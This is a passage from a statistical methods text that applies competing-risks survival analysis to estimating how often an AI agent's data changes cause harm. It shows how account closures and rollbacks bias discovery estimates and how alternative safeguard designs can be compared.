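In the right-hand column of the table, 60% of the harmed customers left, compared with 10% of the others. Statisticians call this informative censoring, because the end of follow-up is evidence about whether harm occurred. The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that closed accounts contain harm at the same rate as open ones, 40 in 850, so it allows for about 7 harmful actions among the 150 closed accounts, when there were 60.

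Let q be the true share of harmful actions, a the share of harmed customers who leave before the check, and b the share of other customers who do. The Kaplan–Meier figure for discovery is then

q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)].

When harm is rare, this is close to q × (1 − a)/(1 − b). The error depends on how much a and b differ, so the overall closure rate, here a modest 15%, is a poor guide to its size. The estimate can also be too high. If all 150 closures had been in unharmed accounts, the supplier would have found 100 harmful actions among 850, or 11.8%.

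Slud and Rubinstein (1983) were less concerned about this problem in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*. They calculated what the Kaplan–Meier estimate would converge to in many invented populations, and found noticeable errors only when censoring was heavy and closely tied to risk. In one example, five equal groups had death rates from 1 to 5, and each group's censoring rate was twice its death rate. Censoring ended follow-up for 67% of people, but the estimate was still 44% at the time when half the population would really have died. The supplier's example has much less censoring but a much larger relative error, because its two groups differ far more. Most customers have no harm to react to, while harmed customers may have a strong reason to leave.

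HIV treatment programmes in Africa show how large the effect can be. *Overestimates of Survival after HAART* reports that in one public programme, nearly 60% of the patients first considered lost had died. Without tracing them, the programme would have missed nearly 60% of all deaths in the first year. *Adjusting Mortality for Loss to Follow-Up*, which covers five programmes, estimates that lost patients died at 6 to 23 times the rate of those still in care. Death stops people from coming to the clinic, so the link between harm and ended follow-up is probably stronger here than it would be for most harm from agents.

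### Why the records cannot reveal the problem

The supplier's records show 150 account closures on day 10, 40 discoveries of harm on day 30, and 810 actions followed by neither. These records fit two explanations equally well. The agent may have done harm 100 times, with 60 of the harmed customers closing their accounts. Or it may have done harm only 47 times, with closure unrelated to harm and 7 of the harmful actions in closed accounts. Following a million actions instead of a thousand would multiply all the numbers but wouldn't help to choose between the two explanations.

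Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this ambiguity is general. Let T be the time when discovery would happen if no account closed, and C the time when closure would happen if nobody discovered anything. The data show only which came first, and when. From these data an analyst can calculate two hazards among actions still open, λ(t) for discovery and κ(t) for closure. If T and C were independent and had exactly these hazards, discoveries and closures would occur among open actions at the same rates as in the real data, and so produce the same records. Any set of records can therefore be explained by independent T and C, even if the two are in fact strongly related.

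A good fit is therefore no evidence that the risks are independent. Tsiatis complained that researchers often assumed independent risks and expressed satisfaction when their model matched the data, even though it was bound to match.

Tsiatis's own example uses the joint distribution

P(T > t, C > c) = exp(−0.1t − 0.2c − δtc),

where δ sets the strength of the dependence. The true net probability of avoiding the first event until time 4 is exp(−0.4), or 67%, whatever the value of δ. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 57% if δ were 0.02 and 30% if δ were 0.1. In this example a late T tends to go with an early C, so the assumption makes the event look more common than it is. When harmed customers leave early, it makes discovery look less common.

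Extra information about each case, in the form of explanatory variables, can sometimes overcome the result. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which it does, for two standard families of regression model. The solution depends on the chosen family being correct, so the supplier would be replacing one assumption with another.

*Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006), a review from reliability engineering, describes a different assumption, called "random signs censoring". A part gives a warning before it fails, and the maintenance crew may notice the warning and replace the part. If the chance of noticing does not depend on when the part would have failed, the parts that do fail have failure times typical of all parts. In the same way, if 60% of harmed customers leave before discovery, regardless of how long discovery would have taken, the delays that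 the supplier observes are typical of all harmful actions. The supplier could then estimate how long discovery takes, but still not how many harmful actions there were. The assumption is doubtful for agents, because the customer has more time to leave when harm takes longer to find.

### What the data can establish without assumptions

Some conclusions hold however closure and harm are related. Every discovery on record by time t is a case with T ≤ t, so the true probability of discovery cannot be lower than the recorded share. And if T ≤ t, then either discovery or closure must have ended follow-up by time t, because whichever came first came no later than T. The true probability therefore cannot exceed the share of actions with either ending. In symbols,

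P(T ≤ t, T ≤ C) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(min(T, C) ≤ t).

These are Peterson's bounds, published in 1976. For the supplier's 1,000 actions, the lower bound is 40/1,000, or 4.0%, which is correct if no closed account contained harm. The upper bound is (40 + 150)/1,000, or 19.0%, which is correct if every closed account did. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom note in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models* (2025) that the data alone cannot narrow these bounds.

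For the 100 changes with rollbacks, the bounds on the net probability of discovery by day 60 are 24.4% and 79.0%. The lower bound is the cumulative incidence of discovery, and the upper bound adds the cumulative incidence of rollback, 54.6%. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 35.2% is one of many possible values within this range. These bounds still treat the 25 changes that left the record for administrative reasons as independently censored.

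The distance between the bounds equals the cumulative incidence of the other ending, so a larger study does not bring them closer. At realistic rates of discovered harm, the upper bound is nearly useless. If clerks had found 2 harmful actions instead of 40, the range would be 0.2% to 15.2%, and almost all of the upper bound would come from closures.

The data restrict the curve's shape slightly more than the bounds suggest. *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other* (Bedford and Meilijson, 1995) illustrates this with ten machines. Five failed, at times 2, 4.5, 5, 7.5 and 7.8, and observation of the other five ended at times 1, 1.5, 3.1, 4.2 and 6.1. By time 5, the share that would have failed is between 30% and 70%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 47.5%. The curve must also rise by at least 20 percentage points between times 4.2 and 5, because two of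 the ten machines failed then. An operator can likewise rule out any discovery curve that rises more slowly than the recorded discoveries.

Bedford and Meilijson also warn that assuming independence can make machines look too reliable. If a machine has two kinds of failure, both with constant hazards, and the first kind would also have a constant hazard on its own, then assuming independence gives the lowest failure rate that fits the data. This result does not carry over directly to agents, because it requires that every machine would eventually fail. Most of an agent's actions have no harm to discover, and if the customers who leave are mainly unharmed, the Kaplan–Meier figure is too high.

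Dividing the actions into groups, such as households and businesses, does not narrow the overall bounds, because the groups' bounds average out to the original ones. Willems and colleagues learn more from such groups by assuming a formula for how a case's characteristics affect the probability at a chosen time. Their method, available in the R package depCensoring, gives a range for each characteristic's effect and assumes nothing about censoring. A supplier could use it to examine whether larger changes do more harm, though the range might be wide.

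Slud and Rubinstein narrow the bounds by limiting the ratio of the hazard after censoring to the hazard among those still under observation. A ratio of 1 gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate, while ratios of zero and infinity give Peterson's bounds. They tried this on 167 men with prostate cancer who died of cardiovascular causes, treating heart attacks as the event and other causes, such as strokes, as censoring. The Kaplan–Meier probability of a fatal heart attack within 38 months was 52.5%. Peterson's bounds were 46.1% and 64.7%, but limiting the ratio to between 0.5 and 2 narrowed them to 49.7% and 56.3%.

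For the supplier, the ratio is roughly how many times more common harm is in closed accounts than in open ones.

| Harm in closed accounts relative to open ones | Harmful actions in closed accounts | Estimated share of all actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 1, as for Kaplan–Meier | 7 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 14 | 5.4% |
| 5 | 35 | 7.5% |
| 8.5, the true ratio in the example | 60 | 10.0% |
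| 21 or more | 150 | 19.0% |

Limiting the ratio to between one half and 2 would give estimates of 4.4% to 5.4%, a range that excludes the true value. A ratio of 8.5 is not absurdly high, since the HIV programmes found ratios of 6 to 23, though an electricity supplier's customers may behave quite differently from patients. An operator who publishes estimates for several ratios should explain why the largest ratio is large enough.

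### Weighting the actions still under follow-up

If the supplier knows why customers leave, it can give more weight to the remaining customers who most resemble those who left. This method, called inverse probability of censoring weighting, gives each action still under follow-up a weight of one divided by its estimated chance of remaining under follow-up.

Suppose that by day 10, 200 of the 1,000 customers had phoned about a bill, including all 100 harmed customers. 120 of the callers left, as did 30 of the other 800 customers. These are the same 150 closures as before.

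| | Actions | Still followed | Weight | Harm found | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer phoned | 200 | 80 | 2.5 | 40 | 100 |
| Customer did not phone | 800 | 770 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Together | 1,000 | 850 | | 40 | 100 |

The weighted estimate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, which is correct. The weighting works because harmed and unharmed callers were equally likely to leave. When follow-up can end at many times, the analyst estimates the chance that it continues through each period and multiplies those chances together, as *Is inverse probability of censoring weighting a safer choice than per-protocol analysis* describes. If an action has a 90% chance of remaining in follow-up through the first month and then an 80% chance of remaining through the second, it has a 72% chance of remaining through both, and its weight is 1/0.72, or 1.39.

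The systematic review *Methodologies for the Emulation of Biomarker-Guided Trials Using Observational Data* says that the method needs exchangeability and positivity, as estimates of the net probability do, and a correct model of the chance of remaining under follow-up. It also warns about extreme weights. If 198 of the 200 callers had left, each of the remaining two would represent 100 actions, and finding harm in one of those two would raise the estimate by 10 percentage points.

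Exchangeability, which here means closure is unrelated to harm among actions with the same recorded history, is the hardest condition to defend. Suppose 90 of the 120 callers who left had been harmed, instead of 60. The supplier's records would be identical and the weighted estimate would still be 10%, but the true share would be 13%. Lillelund, Qi and Greiner (2025), in *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models*, give a medical example in which patients with more advanced tumours relapse sooner and also drop out sooner. If nobody recorded how advanced the tumours were, weighting by the other variables can't fully correct the resulting bias. Their simulations tested how accurately analysts can score prediction models, and the error of the weighted score grew as the dependence between dropout and the event being studied became stronger.

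Weighting is still worth doing when the records contain good predictors of both loss to follow-up and the event being studied. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* advises researchers who suspect informative censoring to look for such predictors first. For an agent's operator, obvious candidates are complaints, missed payments and the size of the change.

### Assuming a strength of dependence

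Another approach is to calculate the result under several assumptions about how strongly closure and discovery are related. A copula is a formula that combines two distributions into a joint one with a chosen dependence. Lindqvist reports a proof by Zheng and Klein that, if the copula is known, the data determine the distribution of each event time. Independence is one such copula, and choosing it gives the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

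Analysts often express the strength of the dependence between closure time and discovery time as Kendall's τ. For two actions chosen at random, τ is the probability that the one with the earlier closure time also has the earlier discovery time, minus the probability that it has the later one. It is 0 if the two times are independent and 1 if actions always have the same order in both.

Lillelund and colleagues give the formula for a common class of copulas:

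S(t) = φ⁻¹( Σ [φ((nⱼ − dⱼ)/N) − φ(nⱼ/N)] ).

Here N is the original number of actions, nⱼ and dⱼ are the number at risk and the number of discoveries on day tⱼ, and the sum runs over days up to t. The function φ depends on the copula. For the Clayton copula, which *Factorial survival analysis for treatment effects under dependent censoring* (2023) uses, φ(u) = (u^−θ − 1)/θ, with θ = 2τ/(1 − τ). The supplier has only one discovery day, with 850 actions at risk and 40 discoveries, so the formula becomes

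S(30) = (1 + 0.81^−θ − 0.85^−θ)^(−1/θ).

If τ is 1/2, then θ is 2 and S(30) is (1 + 1.524 − 1.384)^(−1/2), or 0.937, so the estimated probability of discovery is 6.3%.

| Assumed τ | Estimated probability of discovery by day 30 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% |
| 1/3 | 5.5% |
| 1/2 | 6.3% |
| 2/3 | 8.2% |
| 3/4 | 10.1% |
| Close to 1 | 19.0% |

The supplier would need to assume a τ of about 3/4 to get the true figure. *The C-index illusion* (2026), which applies this kind of analysis to hard drive failures, varies τ from 0 to 0.75 because the data cannot show which value is right. The estimate also depends on the type of copula. With τ at 1/2, the Frank copula, another common choice, gives 8.3% instead of 6.3%.

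Some statisticians try to estimate the strength of the dependence from the data. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) proposes one such method and reviews others. These methods rely on further assumptions, such as a particular shape for one of the distributions or a variable related to both event times. The paper also repeats an earlier warning that the usual likelihood may contain little information about the dependence.

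For agents' actions, τ is hard to choose because most actions cause no harm and so have no discovery time. Few managers could say whether a τ of 1/3 or 3/4 is more realistic. Slud and Rubinstein's ratio is probably more useful, because people who deal with departing customers may have some idea how much more often those customers had been harmed.

### Inspecting a random sample of closed accounts

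The supplier kept the records, so it can check the closed accounts. Suppose clerks inspect 30 of the 150 closed accounts, chosen at random, as carefully as they inspected the open ones, and find harm in 12. Each inspected account represents five closed ones, so the estimate is 60 harmful actions in closed accounts. Adding the 40 from open accounts gives 100, or 10%.

The sample leaves some uncertainty. The standard error of the share in closed accounts is

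√[0.4 × 0.6/29 × (1 − 30/150)] = 0.081,

where the last factor allows for having inspected a fifth of the accounts. The approximate 95% interval is 36 to 84 harmful actions in closed accounts, or 7.6% to 12.4% of all 1,000 actions. Thirty inspections have cut the range from 15 percentage points to about 5, without any assumption about why customers left. If clerks had found no harm in the 30 accounts, the supplier could not have ruled it out in the rest, because the exact upper limit would still be about 12% of closed accounts.

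Medical researchers call this double sampling, and the largest HIV programmes have used it. *Estimated mortality on HIV treatment* (Holmes, Sikazwe and colleagues, 2018) covers 165,464 patients in Zambia, 28,111 of whom had stopped coming to their clinics. Health workers tried to trace a random sample of 2,892 of those who had stopped, by searching records, phoning, and travelling to their communities. They learned whether 2,163 were alive, and 17% of the lost patients had died. Including these results raised the estimated probability of death within two years from 1.9% to 7.0%. At one clinic, the corrected death rate was 23 times the original.

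In *Comparison of Methods for Correction of Mortality Estimates for Loss to Follow-Up*, Kiragga, Castelnuovo and colleagues (2013) checked the method against a smaller group of patients in Uganda whose deaths were almost all known. In the main group, clinics had lost track of 806 of 5,633 patients and found out what had happened to 176 of them, so each of the 176 represented about 4.6 lost patients.

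| Estimated probability of death | One year | Three years |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | 5.5% | 7.4% |
| Corrected with traced patients | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Group with nearly complete follow-up | 15.6% | 19.0% |

The correction removed most of the error in the three-year estimate, but only slightly more than half in the one-year estimate. The agreement at three years may be partly luck, because the corrected figure had a 95% interval of 12.3% to 27.2% and more patients in the comparison group had advanced disease when they started treatment (89%, against 71%).

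Random selection alone is not enough, because inspectors may be unable to resolve some of the selected cases. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) requires that the existing data be enough to predict which selected cases inspectors can resolve, and that the sampling exclude no group entirely. If the supplier erases the records of customers who ask for deletion, the sample provides no information about those customers. The paper also recommends collecting the second round of data by a different method. If harmed customers left without complaining, another complaint form would probably miss them too, but comparing their accounts with an old backup might reveal the harm.

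Missing answers widen the range, and the supplier can calculate by how much. Suppose clerks could inspect only 24 of the 30 accounts and found harm in 10. If the six missing accounts were like the others, the agent did harm in 10.3% of its actions. If all six were harmless, the figure would be 9.0%, and if all six were harmful, it would be 12.0%. This applies Peterson's reasoning to six accounts instead of 150. These figures do not yet allow for chance in the choice of the sample.

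An inspection shows whether an action did harm, but not when someone would have noticed the harm without the inspection. The supplier should therefore use the results to estimate the share of harmful actions, but leave the inspection dates out of its ordinary discovery curve. The HIV researchers had an easier task, because a death has a date even if the clinic learns of it years later. Even so, the Ugandan team had no date for 231 of its 469 deaths and had to estimate those dates from similar patients.

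## How can safeguards be compared when they change rollbacks as well as harm?

The supplier has so far run its agent under one set of safeguards and now wants to test two alternatives. In the fast-rollback design, the IT department restores old copies of the customer tables much more often. In the confirmation design, the agent must show each proposed change to a clerk and wait for approval. The supplier tries all three designs on 1,000 changes each and follows every change for 90 days. As before, a rollback leaves no traces, so it is a competing event.

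Suppose that discovery and rollback each have a constant daily rate, again unrealistically high.

| | Current | Fast rollback | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily rate of discovery | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Daily rate of rollback | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Discovery by day 90 | 8.2% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Rollback by day 90 | 8.2% | 80.9% | 8.4% |
| Neither by day 90 | 83.5% | 15.1% | 87.4% |

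Both alternatives roughly halve the share of changes with a discovery, but for different reasons. Let λ be the daily rate of discovery and ρ that of rollback. On day u, a share exp(−(λ + ρ)u) of the changes is still open, and clerks discover harm from those at rate λ. Adding up the discoveries from day 0 to day t gives the constant-rate formula used earlier:

I(t) = ∫ λ exp(−(λ + ρ)u) du = λ/(λ + ρ) × (1 − exp(−(λ + ρ)t)).

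For the current design, this is 1/2 × 16.5%, or 8.2%. For fast rollback it is 1/21 × 84.9%, or 4.0%, and for confirmation it is 1/3 × 12.6%, or 4.2%. Fast rollback leaves λ, the cause-specific hazard of discovery, unchanged. Clerks still find harm in open changes at the same rate, but they have far fewer open changes to look at. Confirmation halves λ.

### Two regressions with different risk sets

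Analysts usually compare groups with a regression, which can also adjust for differences such as the size of the changes. The most common kind for survival data is Cox regression, which assumes that

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where x is 1 for a change under the new safeguard and 0 for one under the current design. The baseline hazard h₀(t) can have any shape. The hazard ratio, exp(β), must be the same on every day. On each day with a discovery, the method compares the change in question with everything in the risk set, which is the group of changes that count as candidates for a discovery that day. It then chooses the β that makes the observed discoveries most likely.

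Cause-specific Cox regression removes a change from the risk set after a discovery, a rollback or the end of follow-up. Fine–Gray regression does the same, except that it keeps a change in the risk set after a rollback. The table shows the effect on day 30, per 1,000 changes.

| Day 30 | Current | Fast rollback |
|---|---|---|
| Still open (cause-specific risk set) | 942 | 533 |
| Already rolled back | 29 | 445 |
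| No discovery so far (Fine–Gray risk set) | 971 | 978 |
| Expected discoveries that day | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Discoveries / cause-specific risk set | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| Discoveries / Fine–Gray risk set | 0.097% | 0.054% |

The cause-specific hazard ratio is 1 because clerks find harm in the same share of open changes. The ratio of the subdistribution hazards, the rates that Fine–Gray regression uses, is 0.56 on that day.

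Cause-specific regression shows whether a safeguard affects the rate of discovery among changes that are still in place, while Fine–Gray regression shows whether it affects the share of all changes that end in a discovery. For medical research, Reeve and Held (2025) suggest the cause-specific model for studying the causes of a disease and the Fine–Gray (subdistribution) model for prognosis and prediction in *Competing Risks Survival Analysis*, guidance from the University of Zurich.

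Fine and Gray developed their method in *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk* (1999) because a cause-specific hazard does not translate directly into a probability. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), a study of what happens to agents' code after it is merged, cites the method.

With large groups and complete follow-up, the supplier would get these ratios:

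| Compared with the current design | Fast rollback | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery, cause-specific regression | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Discovery, Fine–Gray regression | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Rollback, cause-specific regression | 20 | 1.00 |

An operator who ran only the Fine–Gray regression would think that the two alternatives work about equally well. Fast rollback halves the number of discoveries, but the cause-specific regression for discovery, run alone, would show no effect from it.

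The Fine–Gray ratio of 0.48 is also an average of very different daily ratios, which fall from 1 at the start to 0.17 on day 90 as rolled-back changes accumulate. The regression wrongly assumes that this ratio is constant. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020) explain in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* that the two kinds of hazard ratio usually can't both be constant.

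Their data on 1,835 adults with chronic myeloid leukaemia give a real example. Among patients still alive and free of relapse, those at high risk relapsed at 3.1 times the rate of those at low risk, after adjustment for age. The Fine–Gray ratio for relapse was only 1.9. High-risk patients also died without relapsing at 3.3 times the rate of low-risk patients, which left fewer of them to relapse later.

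### Why keep changes that can no longer have a discovery?

The Fine–Gray risk set seems strange because it includes changes in which nobody can discover harm any more. *For causal analysis of competing risks*, from the statistics training company Statistical Horizons, notes that Fine and Gray themselves called this "unnatural". By day 90, the IT department would already have rolled back 84% of the changes in the fast-rollback risk set.

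The reply is that this risk set is what connects the regression to the cumulative incidence. Putter and colleagues define a reduction factor, r(t), as the share of the Fine–Gray risk set that is still open. With G(t) as the share of all changes still open,

r(t) = G(t) / (1 − I(t)),

and the subdistribution hazard is r(t) × λ(t). This hazard gives the cumulative incidence by itself, through I(t) = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u)λ(u)du), where the integral runs from 0 to t. To get the same probability from cause-specific hazards, an analyst needs the hazard of rollback as well.

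The earlier example of 100 changes, which also included ordinary censoring, shows that the arithmetic works. The Fine–Gray method handles this censoring with weights. The 30 changes rolled back on day 10 count as only 25 on day 30, because a sixth of the open changes were censored between those days. By day 60, those 25 and the ten rolled back on day 30 together count as 20.

| Day | Discoveries | Still open | Rolled back, weighted | Fine–Gray risk set | Subdistribution hazard |
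|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |
| 30 | 5 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 6.7% |
| 60 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10.0% |

The share without a discovery by day 60 is 0.9 × 0.933 × 0.9, or 75.6%, so the cumulative incidence is 24.4%, the same as the Aalen–Johansen estimate. A Kaplan–Meier calculation on this risk set gives the right probability because the rolled-back changes stay in the denominator. Putter and colleagues also show that, when comparing groups, an analyst can get the same Fine–Gray coefficient from the ordinary risk sets by adjusting for the reduction factor. Neither calculation requires assuming that clerks could still find harm in a rolled-back change.

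This answers the objection to the calculation, but the coefficient remains hard to interpret. In *Estimands and Cumulative Incidence Function Regression in Clinical Trials*, Bühler, Cook and Lawless (2024) calculated what Fine–Gray regression would estimate in very large trials where a treatment multiplies each cause-specific hazard by a constant. The Fine–Gray ratio for the event of interest was lower than the cause-specific ratio when the treatment raised the hazard of the competing event, and higher when the treatment lowered that hazard. This happened even when the treatment had no effect on the hazard of the event of interest.

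The shift was larger when competing events were more common. Bühler and colleagues conclude that the model is useful when competing events are rare and the treatment has little effect on them. A safeguard that triggers fast rollbacks meets neither condition, because it makes these competing events common.

The size of the ratio is also easy to misread. *Clarifying the interpretation of subdistribution hazard ratios in competing-risk analyses*, a comment on a thyroid study, recommends using the ratio mainly for its direction and giving cumulative incidences at fixed times to show the size of the risk. For the supplier, "8.2% now and 4.0% with fast rollback" is clearer than "a subdistribution hazard ratio of 0.48".

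### Testing for a difference

In *A Class of K-Sample Tests for Comparing the Cumulative Incidence*, Gray (1988) proposed a test for whether the curves of two or more groups differ. For two safeguards, the null hypothesis is that I₀(t) = I₁(t) at every time t. The test adds up weighted differences between the groups' subdistribution hazards over the whole follow-up. A total far from zero, relative to its standard error, is evidence against the null hypothesis. According to *Testing the treatment effect on competing causes of death*, without censoring, the test is equivalent in large samples to testing whether the Fine–Gray coefficient is zero.

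Unlike Gray's test, the log-rank test compares cause-specific hazards, which here are the rates of discovery among changes that are still open. It treats rollbacks as censoring. With enough data, Gray's test would find a difference between fast rollback and the current design, while the log-rank test would find one only at its usual false-alarm rate. Both results would be correct because the tests compare different quantities. Both tests would find a difference between confirmation and the current design.

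Comparing the two alternatives with each other is harder because their discovery curves cross. Under fast rollback, clerks make most of their discoveries early, before the IT department has rolled back many changes. By day 30 the cumulative incidence is 2.2%, against 1.5% with confirmation. The curves cross at about day 84, and by day 90 fast rollback has slightly fewer discoveries. *Statistical methods to derive efficacy estimates of anti-malarials* warns that the log-rank test can miss differences when survival curves cross. Gray's test has the same weakness here, because early and late differences partly cancel. An operator who picked the comparison date after seeing the curves could make either alternative look better.

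### Why guidance asks for results on every event

The supplier can't understand the fall from 8.2% to 4.0% without knowing that the IT department rolled back 81% of the changes. Medical guidance recommends reporting competing events too, for the same reason. Reeve and Held recommend plotting the cumulative incidence of every competing event and using both kinds of regression. *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, a review of trial methods, says researchers should report and analyse competing events even if these are not part of the trial's main outcome.

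*Methods of competing risks analysis of end-stage renal disease and mortality* advises against the subdistribution (Fine–Gray) model for a minor risk and considers the cause-specific model more appropriate. For an agent's actions, discovery of harm will usually be the minor risk, because rollbacks are likely to be far more common. This is a good reason not to rely on Fine–Gray regression alone, although the cumulative incidence curves remain useful.

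For each safeguard, an operator should therefore publish the curves for discovery and rollback, the share of changes still open, and the cause-specific hazard ratio for each event. If one event's curve moves while its hazard stays the same, the movement comes from the other event. In the confirmation design, for example, the probability of rollback rises from 8.2% to 8.4% although the IT department has changed nothing, because clerks discover harm from fewer changes and slightly more remain for the IT department to roll back.

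The curves should come from the Aalen–Johansen estimator or from a model of both cause-specific hazards. Separate Fine–Gray models for discovery and rollback can give predicted probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

### Fewer harms or slower noticing?

The supplier can't tell from these results whether confirmation made the agent safer. Clerks may reject bad changes before the agent makes them, but they may also be less suspicious of a change that a colleague has approved and take longer to notice harm from it.

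As before, discovery times show only the product of q, the share of changes that do harm, and D(t), the share of those that staff notice by day t. This product is the net probability of discovery, which is the probability that staff would discover harm by day t if there were no rollbacks. If rollbacks are unrelated to harm, this probability is 8.6% by day 90 for the current design and 4.4% for confirmation.

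| | Changes that do harm | Harmful changes noticed by day 90 | Net probability of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current design | 20% | 43% | 8.6% |
| Confirmation, if it prevents harm | 10% | 44% | 4.4% |
| Confirmation, if it slows noticing | 20% | 22% | 4.4% |

The cases in the last two rows can produce the same discoveries and rollbacks on the same days, because D(t) can take whatever shape makes the product match. Any regression on discovery times would therefore fit both equally well, however many changes the supplier followed. Yet the agent does harm 100 times per 1,000 changes in one case and 200 times in the other. The same problem can make a good safeguard look bad, because a monitor that helps clerks notice harm sooner increases the number of discoveries even if the agent does no more harm than before.

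The supplier needs evidence beyond the discovery times, which it could get, for example, by planting test harms with known dates. Suppose it puts 100 wrong merges into dummy accounts under each design, protects them from rollback and does not tell the clerks. If clerks find 43 under the current design and 44 under confirmation, they are noticing harms about as quickly as before, so the fall in discoveries probably reflects fewer harms. If they find 43 and 22, they are noticing harms more slowly under confirmation. The approximate 95% interval for that difference is 8 to 34 percentage points, so 100 planted harms per design are enough to detect a change of this size, but a smaller one could easily be missed.

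Planted harms must be about as hard to find as real ones. They test only whether staff find harm, because dummy customers don't complain about problems such as a missing bill. If most real discoveries start with a complaint, the test could miss the most important change.

The other option is to audit both groups equally. Auditors could inspect 300 randomly chosen changes from each design on the day of execution, before a rollback can remove the evidence. They would expect to find about 60 harmful changes under the current design. Under the confirmation design, they would expect about 30 if confirmation prevents harm, or about 60 if it only delays its discovery. If they found 60 and 30, the approximate 95% interval for the difference would be 4 to 16 percentage points.

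This comparison can work even if the audit doesn't find every harm. If auditors miss a fifth of the harmful changes in both groups, they find 48 and 24, and the ratio is still one half. But if they check approved changes less carefully, the audit repeats the clerks' mistake, so auditors should ideally not know which design each change came from. Harm that appears only later, such as a bill sent to the wrong house, requires a second inspection after the same delay in both groups.

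Researchers can estimate D(t) by planting harms and q by running audits. The discovery curve already gives the product of the two, so either estimate is enough in principle to work out the other. Using both would show whether the three estimates agree.

### Which effect does the operator want to know?

The supplier can randomly assign each change to one of the designs, as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but not every later comparison between them measures a causal effect.

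Hazard ratios are a problem even in a randomised trial. Suppose that, of 1,000 changes, 100 are to bills and 900 are to contact details. Clerks discover harm from the changes to bills at a rate of 50% a month, and from the changes to contact details at 2% a month. Nobody rolls anything back. A safeguard halves both rates in the first month and then has no effect.

| Second month | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
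|---|---|---|
| Bill changes without a discovery so far | 50 | 75 |
| Contact changes without a discovery so far | 882 | 891 |
| Expected discoveries | 42.6 | 55.3 |
| Hazard of discovery | 4.6% | 5.7% |

The hazard ratio in the second month is 1.25 because the safeguard left more bill changes for clerks to find later, not because it made things worse. Young and colleagues give this problem as the reason that ratios of cause-specific or subdistribution hazards do not generally measure causal effects. They reject earlier advice to use cause-specific hazard ratios for causal questions and recommend comparing probabilities instead, though they still use hazards to calculate those probabilities.

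#### The total effect

The total effect is the difference in cumulative incidence between two safeguards, with rollbacks happening as they do under each. In Young and colleagues' notation, it is

P(Yᵃ⁼¹ = 1) − P(Yᵃ⁼⁰ = 1),

where Yᵃ shows whether clerks would discover harm by day 90 if the change ran under safeguard a. Compared with the current design, the total effect is −4.2 percentage points for fast rollback and −4.0 for confirmation.

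Estimating this effect requires the weakest assumptions. If the supplier assigns changes at random and follows all of them for 90 days, comparing percentages is enough. If some accounts close early and the supplier stops following them, the closures must also meet the exchangeability and positivity conditions described earlier.

The total effect includes any reduction that comes from the competing event. Young and colleagues imagine a drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease, and so prevents all deaths from prostate cancer. Likewise, a safeguard that rolled back every change within a minute would prevent nearly all discoveries. Young and colleagues also note that how the reduction happens matters less in some settings. For example, a patient may not care whether a treatment prevents hospital infections only by sending people home sooner.

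A fast rollback may undo a merge before it does harm, or it may only remove the evidence afterwards. The total effect on discoveries can be the same in both cases.

#### The controlled direct effect

The controlled direct effect is the difference between the net probabilities of discovery under the two safeguards. Compared with the current design, the effect is zero for fast rollback and −4.2 percentage points for confirmation.

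To estimate it, the supplier needs exchangeability, positivity and consistency for rollbacks under both safeguards, even if it assigns the safeguards at random. Fast rollback makes estimation harder because it leaves few changes in place. Without discoveries, only 16.5% of changes would go 90 days without a rollback, so each change remaining at day 90 must represent about six.

Young and colleagues estimated both effects in a trial that compared high-dose estrogen with a placebo in 252 men with prostate cancer. With one of their methods, estrogen lowered the probability of dying from prostate cancer within five years by 6 percentage points and raised the probability of dying from other causes by 8 points. They estimated that the reduction would have been only 1 point if no one had died from other causes. The 95% interval for that direct effect ran from a reduction of 20 points to an increase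 of 17, which left unclear whether estrogen directly lowered or raised the risk of death from prostate cancer. For low-risk changes, an operator could get a more direct answer by exempting a random sample from rollbacks, as suggested earlier.

#### Separable effects

Reporting a treatment's effects on both events does not always show how the treatment works. *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) describes two scientists who could estimate a treatment's effects on kidney events and on death, but could not agree on how it caused kidney events. To address such disputes, the paper uses separable effects, a method from *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events* (Stensrud, Young and colleagues, 2019). The method splits the treatment into one component that acts on the event of interest and another that acts on the competing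 event.

Suppose the supplier introduces confirmation and fast rollback together as one package. The two parts are separate settings, so there are four possible combinations.

| Discovery by day 90 | Current rollbacks | Fast rollbacks |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 8.2% | 4.0% |
| Confirmation | 4.2% | 2.1% |

The total effect of the package is −6.2 percentage points. Introducing fast rollbacks without confirmation contributes −4.2 points, a separable indirect effect. Adding confirmation with fast rollbacks then contributes −2.0 points, a separable direct effect. The split depends on which change comes first. If confirmation is added first, with current rollbacks, it contributes −4.0 points and fast rollbacks then contribute −2.2. An operator should therefore say which setting was held fixed.

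If the supplier tested only the full package against the current design, it would have data for two of the four cells. It would estimate the cell with confirmation and current rollbacks by combining the package group's discovery hazard, 0.0005, with the current group's rollback hazard, 0.001. The formula then gives 4.2%, which is correct in this case.

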